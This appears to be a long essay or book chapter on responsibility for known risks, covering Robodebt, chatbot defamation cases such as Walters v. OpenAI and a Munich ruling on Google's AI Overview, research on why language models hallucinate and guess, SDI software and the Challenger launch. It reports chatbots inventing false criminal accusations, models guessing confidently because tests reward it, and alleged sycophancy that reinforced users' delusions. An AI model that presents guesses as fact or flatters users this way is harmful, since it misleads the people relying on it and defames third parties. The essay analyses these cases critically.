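The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. Departments often settled their differences while developing a policy, and ministers treated the final proposal as a guarantee that they had done so. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. If he had asked, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

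The last point shows that asking a question might not have stopped the scheme, but the minister may still have had a duty to ask. The pressure of business is a better excuse, though it excuses a minister presenting a proposal less than it excuses colleagues seeing it for the first time. On the evidence published so far, one can reasonably argue that he was careless. A finding of wilful blindness would require evidence that he suspected the advice was wrong, and the investigators found nothing close to that.

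Much of the officials' reliance on other offices was also circular. Campbell left the law to Social Services. Wilson, at Social Services, had relied on assurances from Human Services that it would not use averaging. When she discovered that it was, she didn't tell the Ombudsman, who accepted her department's view that the scheme was lawful. Musolino then took comfort from the Ombudsman's report. Each could point to another office that had approved the scheme, but none of those approvals came from a competent, independent lawyer with all the facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that advice from such a lawyer in 2015 would very probably have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme as it stood.

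Legal advice could excuse only a mistake about the law, however. Officials could know without it that people who work for half the year don't earn the same amount every fortnight. Justice Murphy thought this should have been obvious to the people who designed and oversaw the system. They could have found the error by working through one hypothetical claimant's earnings by hand.

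## Chatbots that state falsehoods: a known error rate and a choice to guess

Robodebt's officials could have stopped issuing false debts by abandoning income averaging, but a chatbot's maker has no single faulty step to remove. The company knows before release that its product will give mostly true answers and some invented ones, and it usually tells customers so. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, an American court had to decide whether releasing such a product is negligent in itself.

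### An invented lawsuit

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he supplied a link instead, it replied that it couldn't read documents on the internet. He tried the link twice more, and it then described a lawsuit that didn't exist, in which the group's founder accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling money while he was the group's treasurer. Walters had never held that position. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the story was false, and he never published it.

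Walters sued for libel. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, his lawyer, John Monroe, told the court that a prudent person would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". OpenAI knew that ChatGPT did this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

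Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She rejected the negligence argument in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. She wrote that Walters, the plaintiff, had found no case in which a publisher was negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake. She added that such a rule would be strict liability, because it would make OpenAI liable for every false output "no matter the care it took".

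She also ruled that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the story as fact, since ChatGPT had warned him about errors and he had seen it produce fiction before. Monroe disputed this, because Riehl had testified that he had begun to suspect Walters. Finally, she ruled that Walters could recover no damages, because he admitted he had lost nothing and he had not asked for the correction that Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

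Walters also failed to prove "actual malice", the stricter standard of fault that applied because Cason classed him as a public figure. In American libel law, it means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Monroe (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that OpenAI's own warnings proved its recklessness, and compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true. But as AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains, Cason required evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output was probably false. OpenAI had only statistical knowledge, like the tunnel builder who expects deaths but can't say whose, and if one answer in 50 is false, any given answer is still probably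 true.

Walters might have done better with a narrower argument. ChatGPT couldn't open links, so any summary it gave of a linked document was likely to be invented unless the document had been in its training data. An engineer who knew this would have known much more than an average error rate, because she could identify a specific situation in which the program was likely to state falsehoods. She would also have had a simple remedy, which was to make it keep refusing to summarize linked documents. ChatGPT refused at first, but it produced a summary when Riehl persisted.

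### When a lower error rate is cheap

Cason's answer defeats the claim that releasing any system known to make mistakes is negligent. A plaintiff can still argue that it is negligent to release a system without an affordable improvement, which is an ordinary argument about reasonable care. Walters lost on this point because he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently.

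Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a year about named people, and one answer in 100,000 falsely accuses someone of a crime. The company should expect 100 false accusations a year. Suppose also that each does $5,000 of harm, and that the company could prevent 90 of them by spending $200,000 on a check that looks for a source before the chatbot accuses anyone. The check would prevent $450,000 of harm, so under Learned Hand's test the company is negligent if it doesn't add it. Preventing the other ten might cost more than it saved, as with the second switch in the water heater.

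Someone falsely accused in one of those ten cases might still deserve compensation. Cason objected that under strict liability a developer could not operate a chatbot without paying for its mistakes, but a company can pay for them and stay in business. American libel law requires fault largely so that people aren't afraid to speak. It is debatable whether a company needs the same protection for sentences that nobody there has read. Making OpenAI pay would not imply that it was wrong to release ChatGPT.

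On the standard of care, Cason relied on testimony from OpenAI's expert, which Walters didn't rebut, that the company led its industry in reducing false outputs. Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out on his blog that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. If courts compare companies only with each other, the leader has no legal reason to improve, however cheap an improvement would be.

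Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as the standard. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. If courts applied the same reasoning to chatbots, evidence that OpenAI did more than its rivals would be relevant, but courts would also have to ask what OpenAI could have done at a reasonable cost.

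### Why some errors arise in training

The designers' responsibility depends on where a chatbot's false statements come from. Engineers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to imitate a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that it would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Their test mixes true statements with an equal number of randomly chosen false ones, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement more than a certain probability. A model that misjudges many of the statements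 must be giving false ones too much probability, so it will sometimes write them. Its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus two corrections that are usually small.

A model cannot avoid mistakes on this test when the facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday cannot be worked out from her name, for example, so a model can give the date reliably only if it was in the training text. Suppose the text states 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. About a fifth of further questions will therefore be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Because the model imitates text in which people state dates confidently, it will state dates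 for these people too, and nearly all will be wrong.

In the general result, *s* is the share of facts seen once, *N* is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. With *s* at 20 percent, *N* at 100 million and *δ* near zero, the model will get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong.

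A better model can avoid other errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and counted one. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text. The designer has to let the model look it up or teach it to say that it doesn't know.

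Kalai and colleagues argue that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. If it did, designers could fall back on the old excuse that all software has bugs. The result applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and companies train their models further before releasing them. A program that answered only from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful.

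### Why models go on guessing

Further training reduces false statements, but Kalai and colleagues think many remain because of how the industry tests its models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing is the better strategy whenever there is any chance of being right.

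Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of the 1,000 questions on a test and have a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The other guesses and gets 40 of them right, so it ranks higher with a score of 640, but it also makes 360 false statements. A company that trains its models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

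They propose penalising wrong answers. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Below that level of confidence, the model does better to say that it doesn't know and score zero.

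| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of one point, the model that admits ignorance still scores 600, but the one that guesses drops to 280.

Choosing *t* is partly a moral decision. A threshold of 0.9 penalizes a false answer nine times as much as it rewards a correct one, which would be far too strict for a chatbot that suggests films and may be too lenient for one that reports embezzlement. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but that harm varies too much between uses and users for this to be practical. They therefore suggest stating a threshold in each test, even an arbitrary one.

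A company selling a chatbot can't avoid the question so easily, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Riehl might reasonably have wanted an answer that was 60 percent likely to be true, since he could check it, but Walters could only lose from the guess. If the company sets its threshold for answering by what satisfies users, it doesn't account for the harm to people like Walters.

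### How far is guessing a design choice?

There is some evidence that models guess even when they have information that should stop them. This matters because designers would have little choice about the guessing if it happened only because models couldn't tell what they didn't know. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model produced a word, they measured whether it leaned towards starting an answer or an admission of ignorance. Given one question of each kind, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, so they had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. They still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 to 41 percent across models. The models with the lowest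 and highest shares came from different companies and differed in size, so their designers' choices may explain only part of the gap.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5 percent of the model's total, and trained a simple program to read them. The program chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default, and cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5. They got similar gains with somewhat larger models, though none as large as the leading commercial ones. If the method works for commercial models too, it could be the kind of cheap precaution that Walters failed to identify.

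The number of false statements a model makes depends on how many questions it gets right as well as how often it guesses, so a model that guesses less can still make more of them. A model that answers 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60 percent of the rest makes 60 false statements. One that answers 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to only 20 percent of the rest makes 120. A model can also be wrong about something stated often and confidently in its training text. Such errors aren't guesses in the ordinary sense, and a company can't remove them by telling the model to answer only when it is confident.

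Declining to answer has drawbacks too. If a model has a 40 percent chance of being right on each of 400 difficult questions, declining them all would avoid about 240 false answers but withhold about 160 correct ones. A programmer looking for a fault in her code would rather have the guesses, because she can test each one in a minute. A patient asking whether two drugs are safe together can't test the answer, and a wrong one could be much worse for her than none. A chatbot that often declines may also lose customers to one that presents guesses as fact, which would leave the public no better off.

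But a model that is unsure can do more than invent an answer or refuse to give one. It can give a less specific answer, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of replying "Sometime in autumn" when asked for a date. It can also say that it is guessing. The company may have good reasons to let the model guess, but it is hard to think of a good one for presenting a guess as established fact.

### Warnings and the people they don't reach

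OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters*, both as evidence of reasonable care and as a reason for Riehl not to believe the story. AEI defends giving warnings this weight as good policy, since it encourages companies to warn users and encourages journalists to check what they read. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, doubts that the argument will last, because as people come to trust chatbots more, they will be more likely to believe what they read despite a disclaimer.

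A general warning also doesn't identify which answers are false. It helps a reader who has the time and skill to check, but not the person named in a false answer, who may never learn of it.

A German court gave Google's similar argument much less weight. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of May 28, the Munich regional court considered an "AI Overview", the summary that Google's model writes above its search results. Someone had searched for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices and connected it to unrelated companies. None of the web pages it cited made that connection, and the first didn't mention the publisher at all.

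Google argued that it was only presenting other people's content, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Google couldn't be expected to check every website in its search results, but it could compare its summary with the source pages. A reader's ability to disprove a false statement with more research doesn't excuse it. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

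The judges also found that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so the case doesn't fully settle what a prominent warning would have changed. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

The court didn't award damages, but it ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so a German judge could agree with Cason that OpenAI wasn't negligent and still order it to stop repeating a false claim about Walters. The two courts disagree more about what a reader can be expected to check than about when a company is to blame.

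Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google planned to appeal. A spokesperson said that the "vast majority" of AI overviews were accurate. That may be a good reason to keep the feature, but it does not answer the complaint of a publisher wrongly described as a fraud in an inaccurate overview.

### After someone has complained

The publishers complained to Google on February 2, 2026, but a search eight days later still produced a very similar summary. The Munich court was willing to consider that Google might have to check an overview only after someone objected to it, but this didn't help Google, because it hadn't checked even after the complaint.

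Google knew only that some of its summaries were false until a complaint gave it reason to think that a particular claim about a particular company was false. It could then check the sources, so ignoring a specific complaint is much harder to excuse than having an error rate.

An American lawsuit may test this point. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's chatbots repeatedly invented crimes and scandals about him. He complained publicly in December 2023 and again in February 2024, and a Google employee who corresponded with him said she had been unable to help. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false reports of sexual assault, stalking and a criminal record. All of them came after Google's legal department received two letters from him that summer.

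In July, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, Delaware courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so she did not decide whether Starbuck's allegations were true.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams replied that Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including expert testimony about OpenAI's precautions and warnings. Adams had no evidence of what Google's disclaimers said or whether anyone who read about Starbuck had seen them, so she left the disclaimer argument for later. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the story was probably false, whereas Starbuck said he had told Google about the problem beforehand.

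Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He says that Google's AI produced text stating that its makers had deliberately designed it to damage his reputation, and that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams let him rely on this for now because she couldn't rule out that the text was true. But a program that produces false reports of criminal convictions can just as easily produce false statements about its own design and use. If the chatbot's output is the only evidence of Google's purpose, he should lose that part of the argument.

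The letters could be much better evidence if they identified the same false claims. If the people responsible for the chatbot read such letters and did nothing, Google might have been reckless or worse. Google may have learned little new from letters that complained only in general terms. Starbuck will also have to show that the knowledge reached the people responsible, since actual malice belongs to individuals and not to a company as a whole. As at Boeing, a large organisation can receive a warning without anyone who could act on it understanding it.

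Even a company that takes a complaint seriously may find it hard to correct the problem. A newspaper can withdraw an article, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so blocking one false story about Starbuck may not prevent another. Google could still make its chatbots decline to discuss accusations against him unless they have a reliable source. People would lose some true information about a public figure, but that loss seems acceptable after repeated false accusations of rape.

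### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

US states began to sue OpenAI in 2026 over how it had designed and sold ChatGPT, starting with Florida in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the company "knowingly released" ChatGPT while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state is suing under product liability law and for negligence and deceptive trade practices.

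Florida's complaint against OpenAI is partly about false answers. It cites a 2025 study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45 percent of answers about world events, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Florida contrasts such failures with OpenAI's public assurances about safety.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026)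 reports that the suits rely on consumer protection laws and accuse the company of a "reckless pursuit of profit".

These are allegations, and they describe several states of mind. "Knowingly released" could mean only that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would sometimes cause harm, as the makers of cars and kitchen knives know their products will. The charge would be much more serious if OpenAI knew that a particular feature was hurting children and kept it. To prove recklessness, the states would have to show that the risk was unjustified as well as known, which depends on what OpenAI could have changed and what users would have lost. The charge of deception concerns what OpenAI told its customers. As in the fraud case against Boeing, a court could find that a company misled people about a product without deciding whether the company should have released it.

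The claim about agreeableness also goes beyond Walters's complaint. Some false answers are a by-product of pretraining that OpenAI would be glad to eliminate. But if the states are right, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be agreeable because this kept people using it, and the same quality made it agree with users who were deluded or planning violence. OpenAI could still say it never wanted those results, but it would have a harder time blaming them on a technical limitation.

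In its reply, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, though "no system can be perfect". It also asked for industry-wide rules. In *Walters*, similar arguments succeeded against a plaintiff who had no evidence of a better design. They would be much less persuasive against a state that could point to a specific, affordable change OpenAI had considered and rejected.

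## Missile defence software: an engineer who declined to build

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, aimed to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with computer-controlled weapons in orbit and on the ground. David Parnas, a computer scientist, objected to the system because he thought no engineer could honestly promise to build it.

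In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI invited Parnas to join a panel on the computing. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the panel paid $1,000 a day. He writes in *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Parnas, 1987) that he heard SDI was a way out of the arms race. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, which made him an unlikely critic. He resigned on June 28 and sent with his letter the eight short essays that make up *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

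### Why nobody could trust the software

Engineers can trust a bridge after a few tests because its behaviour is continuous, so a small change in the load makes only a small change in the strain. If it carries 10 tonnes and 30 tonnes safely, it will carry 20. Parnas argues that a few tests can't justify the same trust in software, because a tiny change in the input can make a program follow an entirely different path. The Therac-25's counter worked on 255 passes in a row, then caused the software to skip a safety check on the 256th.

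Testers can't try every case either. A program that depends on 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^50 possible combinations, about a quadrillion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take 36 years, and each further condition would double the time. Programs have little of the repetition found in computer chips, which also switch between discrete states but consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely.

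Parnas argues that most software becomes useful, despite its flaws, through trial and error. Programmers release a program once they find new errors slowly enough, then fix it as users find more. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and military trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

SDI would have removed the conditions that make this method work. Unlike most engineers, its designers would have faced an opponent who wanted their program to fail. To tell warheads from decoys, a program has to assume something about how each will look to a sensor. The designers wouldn't have known this, because the Soviet Union could change the appearance of both, even on the day of the attack.

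The programmers also wouldn't have known which parts of their own system would still be working, because an attacker could destroy any of them. Programmers can make software degrade gradually when equipment fails, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which a missile defence met: past experience showed which failures to expect, those failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm.

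Nobody could have tested the program realistically without a nuclear war, and the war would have ended before anyone could find and correct a fault. About 3,000 successful trials in a row give 95 percent confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, by the arithmetic used for the Therac-25, but the missile defence would have had no realistic trials before its only battle.

A mathematical proof cannot replace testing, because it shows only that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification describes decoys wrongly, a program proved correct will still shoot at them. In 1985 Parnas had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long, though programmers have since verified far larger ones. He had spent years applying the best available methods to a Navy aircraft program, and he found that they reduced errors without eliminating them. He wrote that if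 he were given the job of building SDI's software and all the resources he wanted, he "could not do it".

Parnas sometimes claimed more than his argument supports. It shows that nobody could be confident the software would work, but the software might still have worked. In a letter of July 1985, McCarthy (1985), a computer scientist at Stanford, accused critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. In a draft from the same month, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he objected that no law of computer science prevents anyone from verifying even the most complex program. He was right, but a government that means to stake its cities on a program needs a better reason to trust it than the lack of a proof that it must fail.

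### The panel's answer

The rest of the panel stayed on. Their report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluded instead that engineers could write the software with technology that might be available within several years.

The group conceded more to Parnas than this suggests. It called control of the battle the paramount problem of strategic defence and accepted that only a war could test the whole system. It also found all the contractors' plans it saw inadequate. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add cheaply at the end.

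The panel proposed making the parts of the system less dependent on each other. Groups of satellites would rely mostly on their own data instead of one central file that tracked every object in the sky. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead, but the panel found that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent. The looser design would let engineers test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform. The United States already judged its own nuclear missiles this way. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners expect about 80 percent of such missiles to do so in a war, because a malfunction in one doesn't usually cause a malfunction in another.

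That inference assumes the layers fail independently. Suppose 10,000 warheads have to pass three layers of defence, each of which stops 90 percent of what reaches it. If the layers fail independently, about ten warheads get through. If there is also a 1 in 20 chance that a shared fault disables all three layers at once, the expected number rises to about 510. The shared fault accounts for nearly all of that number, so adding satellites would hardly reduce it.

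Decentralising a system protects it against the loss of a command centre or a radio link, but not against a mistake in a program that every satellite carries. Separate teams could write different versions, but these are less independent than engineers had hoped. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported running a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Two or more versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. An attacker who found a decoy that fooled one satellite could also expect it to fool many others.

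The group also wanted extensive simulations, including mock attacks that engineers would run through the deployed system. These could expose many faults, but a simulated attack contains only the tricks its author has thought of.

Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, argued its case against Parnas at a public debate at MIT in 1985. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, reduces the exchange to "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and thinks Parnas was essentially right. This summary is a little unfair to the panel, since ease of testing was one of its main reasons for the design. But Parnas had a good reply when the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, cited the space shuttle as an example of large and complex software. He said that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but a president can't call Moscow to delay a nuclear war.

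Whether a decentralised defence would have been good enough depends on its purpose. The panel didn't expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It wanted them to stop enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and even an unreliable defence might do that. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, used a similar argument in 2001 for deploying missile defences before testing was complete. But Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete. *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) argues that an untrustworthy defence would not let the country abandon deterrence, the threat to retaliate. Doubt about whether an attack would succeed may make an attacker hesitate, but a country has to be sure its defence works before it gives up its deterrent. An unreliable defence could also do harm. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the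 Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas predicted that SDI would provoke other countries to develop countermeasures and build more nuclear weapons.

### Taking money for a promise one doesn't believe

Some of Parnas's colleagues agreed with him about the software but still wanted the project to continue because it would pay for good research. Scientists who knew Reagan's system wasn't real would tell Parnas, "it is good for my laboratory". The Scientist's *So They Say* quotes a Citicorp vice president who supposed that nobody, except perhaps the president, believed SDI would work. He saw it as the only agreed way to pay for expensive high technology.

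In 1985 Parnas asked whether this attitude was honest, but wrote that he was no expert on moral questions and offered no answer. By 1988 he had an answer, and subtitled his essay "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". His argument was roughly that voters and Congress were paying for protection from nuclear weapons but couldn't judge whether anyone could write the software, so they depended on people who could judge. An engineer who thinks the task impossible and takes the money without saying so lets them go on believing something false and profits from it. That would be wrong even if her research were excellent and no missile was ever launched.

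The complaint, like the fraud charge against Boeing, is about honesty, so an engineer can answer it by telling her sponsors what she thinks. She could have taken the money with a clear conscience if Congress had been told that it would buy better sensors and programming tools but probably no trustworthy shield, and had approved it anyway. Parnas thought such research should have its own budget, managed by scientists and engineers competent to judge it. He had seen the Pentagon spend millions on a Navy computer with no technical merit, and he noted that everyone on the SDI panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

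SDI's defenders replied that research is not deployment. The White House said the programme would give a future president and Congress the knowledge to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build anything. This is a fair answer for anyone who was unsure whether the system could work, since research is how people find out. Cohen supported SDI on defence grounds, and *SDI* (Cohen and Parnas, 1987) presents his view of professional responsibility alongside Parnas's. Two engineers can accept the same duty of honesty and act differently because they disagree about the software.

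Parnas was sure, however, and he knew how research programmes acquire defenders. When he reviewed the design of that Navy computer in 1971, he found it inept. He and other scientists took several years to convince senior officers that the computer was a waste of money, because contractors and civil servants expected it to advance their careers. SDI was a vastly larger programme. Still, Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built it, so in this case spending on research did not commit the country to deployment.

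### What the professional codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, states the norm most directly in its 2018 code of ethics. A system "for which future risks cannot be reliably predicted" requires frequent reassessment of risk as it evolves in use, or it "should not be deployed". The makers of most software, including chatbots, can reassess it in use, but a missile defence would have seen no real use before its only battle, so under the code it should not be deployed.

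As Bowyer quotes it, the software engineering code shared by the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society requires engineers to have a "well-founded belief" in a program's safety before they approve it. They must also have good grounds for thinking that the program does what its specification requires, that it has passed suitable tests, and that it won't make people's lives worse, reduce their privacy or damage the environment. Engineers should disclose dangers to the appropriate people and tell a client promptly if they think a project is likely to fail.

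This code puts the burden of proof on whoever approves. An engineer who is merely unsure lacks a well-founded belief, so she should withhold approval even if respected colleagues are confident. Under such a rule, Parnas did not have to prove that SDI would fail.

The National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Under a separate rule, she must not sign plans that don't meet engineering standards, and if her employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

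The rule about being overruled leaves the engineer to work out which authority is appropriate. She may have very little time to do it.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended that NASA not launch *Challenger* the next morning. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between sections of each booster had eroded on earlier flights, most of all on the coldest, and if one failed the shuttle could explode. The forecast was close to freezing, and the company had done almost no tests below 40°F. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter, reprints an account of that night by Michael Davis, the philosopher who criticised engineers for using complexity as an excuse.

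NASA's managers were behind schedule and wanted to launch. They pressed Thiokol to reconsider, and Jerald Mason, a senior executive there, decided that the O-rings should hold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, repeated his objections until Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then approved the launch. An O-ring failed, and all seven astronauts died.

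The engineers had little data, but it supported them better than NASA's managers thought. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of earlier flights to estimate the chance that the joints would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was 13 percent or more at 31°F and around 2 percent at 60°F, so NASA could have avoided most of the danger by waiting for a warmer day.

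The engineers who objected did what their profession asks, but objecting left the decision to others. Lund could do more, because NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval and Thiokol's manager for the shuttle would not sign without Lund's. His approval is hard to defend and close to reckless, because he had noticed the risk, he had no new test results, and the launch offered little beyond keeping to the schedule and some good publicity. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later complained that the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof by asking the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe.

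Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. A refusal stops a project only if nobody can bypass the person refusing. Even when someone can, the person who refuses avoids giving an assurance they don't believe.

Nobody resigned that night, and a resignation would have achieved nothing by morning. Resigning works slowly, by depriving a project of someone's skill or reputation. It suited Parnas because he was an adviser with no launch to veto, and his reputation made the panel more credible. An engineer who can still block a dangerous decision will usually do more good by staying and blocking it.

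Warning others is a further step, and the general public may be the wrong audience. A call to a newspaper at midnight would probably not have stopped the countdown. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol had first advised against launching. The crew didn't know either. Those officials were an appropriate authority, and arguably so was the shuttle's commander. Parnas, by contrast, had months, and Reagan had made his promise to the whole country, so it made sense to tell the public that engineers couldn't keep it. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Parnas told a congressional committee in December that the United States could never be confident in the software.

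Richard De George, a philosopher who wrote about the duties of the Pinto's engineers, argued that an engineer may go public if a product threatens serious harm and she has already tried her superiors and every other channel in the company. She is obliged to do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. These conditions suit a car that will be on sale for years better than a launch twelve hours away, because the engineer might not have time to try every channel before the launch.

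### When to decline

The codes don't specify how dangerous a system has to be before an engineer should refuse to work on it. Every large system carries some risk, so a ban on building anything unsafe would rule out aircraft and hospitals. More useful criteria are how severe a failure would be, how far one fault could spread, whether anyone could stop or reverse the damage, whether the people at risk have given informed consent, and what alternatives they have.

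| | Water heater with the tougher spring | *Challenger* on January 28, 1986 | SDI as a replacement for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A serious burn | Death of the crew | Destruction of cities |
| Spread | One household per failure | One crew per failure | The whole country, from one fault |
| Reversibility | The company can recall the rest | No way to shut down a booster after ignition | No time for repairs |
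| Consent | Some buyers, but not tenants | The crew accepted spaceflight but didn't know of this danger | The public heard that it would be safe |
| Alternatives | Second switch for $15 | A warmer day | Keep the deterrent; negotiate |

The answers don't add up to a score. Severity alone can't settle the question, because surgeons risk killing people every day. Spread and reversibility matter most when nobody can estimate how likely a failure is. Learned Hand's formula requires a probability, which the heater company can get from its test bench. When testing can't provide a probability, the designer needs another way to limit the loss, such as an independent safeguard, a small first release or enough time to intervene.

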